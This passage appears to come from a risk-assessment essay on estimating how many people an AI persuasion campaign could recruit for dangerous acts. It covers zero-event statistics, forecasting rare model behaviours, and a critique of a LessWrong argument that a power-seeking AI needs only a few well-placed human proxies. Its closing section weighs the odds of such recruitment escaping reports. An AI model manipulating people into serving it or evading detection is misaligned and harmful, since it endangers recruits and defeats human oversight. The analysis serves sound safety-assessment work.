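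Plans that depend on several people are more likely to fail. If three people must each do their part and each has an independent 30% chance of doing so, the plan succeeds 2.7% of the time. At 81% each, it succeeds 53% of the time. A plan that needs one person's help over a long period has the same problem. If one helper in ten drops out each week, 28% remain after twelve weeks.

When a campaign ends, people who have already agreed may also be unable to follow through if they still need instructions, materials or payment. The expected total of p/d counts every recruit gained before the report, so it is too high for slow tasks.

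A case in the Kyiv region shows how one recruit's detention can affect another recruit. UA.News' *Russia recruited teenagers to carry out sabotage operations in the Kyiv region* reports that, according to the SBU, Russian handlers used deception and threats to recruit a 17-year-old and a 16-year-old separately. The older boy set fire to several trucks and was also supposed to leave materials for the younger one to block a road. The SBU detained the 17-year-old after the fire and uncovered the roadblock plan before the 16-year-old could carry it out.

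## Estimating rare recruits from limited data

Public cases of recruitment leave out the people who refused. Experiments include them, but a study of a serious request would probably produce no recruits. An assessor would then have to work out how high the true recruitment rate could still be.

### When a study finds nobody

Suppose a model talks with 1,000 people and asks each of them to do something, and none of them does it. If each had a probability *p* of complying, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1,000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one recruit. If none of *n* participants complies, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues,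 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

| Participants, none of whom acts | 95% upper limit | Recruits per million conversations at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 77,000, as in the largest AISI study | 0.004% | 39 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A study that finds no recruits among 1,000 people therefore can't rule out a campaign that gets thirty helpers from 10,000 conversations. Researchers would need about 300,000 participants, not counting a control group, to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. At the earlier price of $2.39 per conversation on Prolific, that would cost about $717,000, but Prolific doesn't have 300,000 active users in the United States.

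Even a study of that size could fail to exclude a rate of 1 in 100,000, because a single recruit would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 63,000. If the true rate were one in a million, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one recruit among the 300,000.

A government or a large company could pay for such a study, but the ethical problem would remain. Researchers would have to ask 300,000 people to do something dangerous and let those who agreed go far enough to count as recruits. Some participants might act on the idea after the study ended. Researchers could stop participants as soon as they agreed, or use a harmless task that looks dangerous. Either would reduce the risk, but the first wouldn't measure whether people followed through, and the second would still deceive people into thinking they were committing a serious offence.

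### From an upper limit to an estimate

The upper limit is a poor choice when an assessor needs a single number for the product formula. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends combining the result with what was known beforehand. In one of its examples, none of 167 patients given a new contrast agent for medical scans has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. Suppose that before seeing the data, the doctors' best estimate for the new agent is also 0.15%, and they think there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their estimate falls to 0.022%.

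The starting belief strongly affects the estimate when a study finds no events. Winkler and colleagues express this belief as a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which can be read as equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. The next table shows their method applied to a study that found no recruits among 1,000 people.

| Belief before the study | Estimated recruits per million conversations afterwards |
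|---|---|
| Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | About 1,000 |
| Another common neutral choice (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | About 500 |
| The rate is around 1 in 10,000 (a = 0.1, b = 999.9) | 50 |

The two supposedly neutral choices give estimates that differ by a factor of two. Both also assume beforehand that the rate is as likely to be above 50% as below it, which is implausible for a request for dangerous help. The third choice is more sensible, but its estimate comes mostly from the assessor's judgement, because the study only halved the starting estimate.

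Using a cautious upper limit can also make a risk look smaller. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% with the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% with their best estimate of that rate, almost three times as high.

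A test may also produce no reports. If 1,000 conversations produce none, the upper limit on the reporting risk is 0.3% per conversation. For a campaign that recruits at 0.3% per conversation and ends at the first report, the ratio p/d then gives one recruit. If the real reporting risk is 0.01%, the ratio gives 30. Using the upper limit can therefore make the campaign look less dangerous than it is.

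Multiplying several upper limits causes the opposite error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this makes the estimate more pessimistic than the intended 5% level. Suppose one study finds that nobody in 1,000 accepts a request, and another that nobody in 1,000 follows through. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the true product of the two rates has only about a 0.8% chance of exceeding the product of their upper limits.

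### Who is missing from a paid panel

The rule of three accounts for chance but assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people the campaign would talk to. Persuasion experiments usually draw participants from paid panels, which may leave out two groups that matter here. No study described so far measures how much either omission changes the rate of serious help, so we know only the likely direction of each error.

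People who ignore messages from strangers are unlikely to join a panel. They would hardly ever become recruits, so a panel without them gives too high a rate for the whole population. The product formula corrects for this by multiplying by the share of people who converse.

The most susceptible people may be missing too. People who are very isolated or in crisis may not sign up for surveys, and researchers often exclude participants who fail attention checks or leave early. Their absence makes the panel's rate too low. If highly susceptible people are ten times less likely than others to take part, a study of 300,000 participants that finds no recruits rules out a rate of 1 in 100,000 on the panel, but the rate outside it could still be nearly 1 in 10,000. If such people never take part, even a very large panel provides no information about them.

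These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because people who ignore strangers may be most of the population, while the highly susceptible may be a few per million. A panel could therefore overestimate how many people would sign a petition and still miss everybody who would agree to something dangerous. For paid requests, a panel could instead overrepresent susceptible people, because people who badly need money may be more likely than others to join one.

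### Extrapolating from the highest risks

Developers face a similar problem when they test models. A model may behave well in 1,000 test queries but fail on some of the billions it receives after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting such failures from small tests.

For each query, the method measures an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log p). Using only the ten highest scores, it fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

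Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If the trend follows a straight line, the number halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 1 in 100 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1 in 10 for the riskiest in 100,000. The method therefore predicts that the model will misbehave after release, even if it never did during the test.

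Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer in up to 500,000 queries.

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by factors in the thousands. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the highest scores.

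Later studies have also had some success. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and found the forecasts reliable. But that required extrapolating to only about twice as many queries, and the researchers had divided the set at random, so both parts contained the same kinds of query.

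In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in steps. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, generate variations of them and repeat the process. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. However, their estimates vary substantially with the distribution of prompts, and they say the figures should not be read as rates in actual use.

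These methods would be difficult to apply to people. A researcher can send the same query to a model 500 times and count the bad answers, or often read the probability directly from the model. But a person will remember a request they have already heard, so a persuasion experiment usually records one yes or no per person, which leaves no individual probabilities to rank. Researchers also can't create slight variations of the participant who came closest to agreeing.

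Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They did not test what happens when the distribution changes, or when people adapt their queries to the model. A campaign would involve different people from a paid panel, and the AI might also change its approach as it learned.

The straight-line method could produce an even larger error when a rare, high-risk group is absent from the test but present after release, a case analysed in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). In the earlier example, one person in 100,000 always accepts, and a line fitted to the ten most susceptible of 1,000 participants would almost certainly miss this group.

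Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's *propensity* to manipulate from its *efficacy*, the effect on people's beliefs and actions. Extrapolation could still help estimate propensity, in this case how often a model would ask users for unlawful help. But we can't estimate from model outputs how many users would then give it, which is a question of efficacy.

### A full estimate for a million contacts

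Because of these gaps, an assessor must give a range for each input. The table does this for a million contacts. All the inputs are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out reporting. The last column shows how the result changes when one input moves from its low value to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Recruits if only this input changes |
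|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who converse | 0.1% | 0.9% | 5% | 3 to 150 |
| Share who accept | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 2.7 to 135 |
| Share who follow through | 10% | 30% | 50% | 9 to 45 |
| **Recruits** | **0.1** | **27** | **1,250** | |

The high estimate is 12,500 times the low one. The shares who converse and accept each contribute a factor of 50, and follow-through contributes a factor of five. Research could narrow the range for the share who converse, because a few hundred dollars of advertising is enough to measure roughly how many people reply. Acceptance of a serious request is much harder to measure, so it would probably remain the largest source of uncertainty. Even the low value for acceptance may be too high, since the share in the earlier bell-curve example was only 2 in 10,000.

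The extreme results require all three inputs to be low or all three to be high. Suppose the inputs are independent, and each has a 25% chance of taking its low value, a 50% chance of its middle value and a 25% chance of its high value. The chance that all three are high is 1 in 64. The median result is about 26 recruits, close to the middle estimate, but the mean is 92, and about a fifth of that mean comes from the case where all three inputs are high.

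The mean is higher because the inputs multiply. An estimate of 27 can be too high by at most 27, but it can be too low by hundreds. If the true number is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher, it is either 2.7 or 270, and the mean is about 136.

The same problem affects estimates of how many civilisations exist in our galaxy, which also multiply several very uncertain numbers. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, randomly combined published values for these numbers and got a mean of 53 million civilisations but a median of 100. In a simpler example, they multiplied nine probabilities, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for all nine gives an expected 100 civilisations and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. When they drew each probability at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

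### The chance of having any recruits

A plan that needs one helper depends on the chance of getting at least one. If people act independently and the expected number of recruits is *N*, that chance is

chance of at least one recruit = 1 − e^(−N)

The chance of getting at least one recruit is 9.5% when the expected number, *N*, is 0.1, 63% when *N* is 1 and 95% when *N* is 3. The rule of three rests on the same calculation as the last figure, since a study expected to find three recruits has a 5% chance of finding none.

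The expected number of recruits, *N*, and the chance of at least one recruit can give very different impressions of the risk. In the full estimate, *N* rises 12,500-fold from the low case to the high one, while the chance rises only about tenfold, from 9.5% to nearly 100%. Doubling a model's persuasiveness barely changes the chance if *N* is already 27, but nearly doubles it if *N* is 0.1. Rounding an *N* of 0.1 down to zero would be a mistake, because if twenty separate campaigns each have an *N* of 0.1, the chance that at least one gains a recruit is 86%.

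When *N* is uncertain, the assessor should average the chance over its possible values, as with the reporting risk. The result depends on whether the inputs tend to be high together. A trusted assistant might get more replies, more acceptances and more follow-through than a stranger, so all three inputs would be high or low together. But a vague or paid invitation might attract many people who have no interest in the request, which would raise the number of conversations and lower the share of people who accept. The table uses the same inputs and probabilities as before.

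| How the inputs vary | Median recruits | Mean recruits | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 26 | 92 | 92% | 42% |
| All low, all middle or all high | 27 | 326 | 77% | 40% |
| High conversation share with low acceptance share, and vice versa | 20 | 21 | 99.9% | 22% |

When all the inputs move together, the mean number of recruits more than triples, but the chance of finding anyone falls because the worst case for the campaign now has a 25% chance of occurring. When conversation and acceptance move in opposite directions, the campaign almost always finds somebody but seldom finds many people. For a plan that needs one helper, ranking the three cases by mean recruits gives the reverse of the correct order.

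Uncertainty has the opposite effect when the plan needs a rare kind of person. If one recruit in 1,000 has the necessary access, the middle inputs give a 2.7% chance of finding such a person. Averaging over the independent inputs raises this to about 7%, mainly because of the cases with hundreds of recruits. An assessor who used only the middle inputs would therefore underestimate this risk and overestimate the chance of finding at least one recruit of any kind.

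### When a few people could be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI seeking power might need only a few helpers in the right positions. If so, it would not have to be far more persuasive than humans can be. Some of the argument's premises are much better supported than others.

The post begins by arguing that since people such as Lenin and Napoleon have taken over countries, an AI could in principle help a human proxy do the same. It adds that 20th-century dictators had enough power for an AI's purposes, because they could order people to build whatever infrastructure the AI needed. These examples show that takeovers are possible, but not how often attempts succeed. The author acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail.

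The next premise is that success isn't purely a matter of luck. An AI could wait years for a crisis and support many proxies at once, concentrating on those who made progress. If 100 proxies each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 9.5%. But proxies would compete for the same positions, and if one were exposed, investigators could be led to others.

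The post then argues that proxies would be easy to find, because some people already act in the interests of chatbots even when doing so greatly harms them. As with the Reddit accounts described earlier, these cases don't show how common such people are. The author concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to influence other people too. Even then, someone an AI can easily influence may have no chance of gaining political power.

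Under the final premise, an AI would not need to recruit many people. If it won over the head of a major AI company, it could gain access to hundreds of millions of users and to the software that the company's models write. The post argues that leaders of these companies would be more susceptible than most people, because they reached their positions partly by expecting AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped create. The only other support it offers is impressions of individuals. One commenter suggests that even five fairly capable people with different skills could achieve a lot if they trusted each other through a shared AI.

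This premise changes the calculation because few people hold such positions. If there were 50 and the AI talked to each once, each would need about a 1.4% chance of accepting and following through for the AI to have an even chance of recruiting at least one. If each person's chance were 2 in 10,000, the AI's chance would be 1%. The AI can't make up for a low acceptance rate by reaching more people here, so the plan depends more on persuasion than a mass campaign does.

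The main reply, which the post attributes to a friend of the author, is that people adapt to new forms of manipulation and that anyone trying to gain power has rivals who want to stop them. The author answers that revolutions are common and that some dictators have kept power for life.

*my brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a small experiment that illustrates both positions. Its author opened a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, promised to try hard to settle it as "no", and invited users to persuade him to choose "yes". He called persuasion "thermostatic" because greater effort by one side provoked greater effort by the other. He still chose "yes" in the end, after users offered inducements that included pledges of about $4,000 to charity. A commenter pointed out that peer pressure works the other way, because people join in when they see others pushing. One person's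 experience can't settle which pattern is more common.

The opposing side could also see most of what the persuaders were doing. A mass campaign is similarly visible, but a private conversation may not be. If each conversation has a 0.1% chance of leading to a report that ends the campaign, an AI has a 95% chance of completing 50 conversations. People in powerful positions may be more likely than others to report an approach, and they often have security staff to report it to. If the risk were 5% per conversation, the chance of completing all 50 would fall to 8%.
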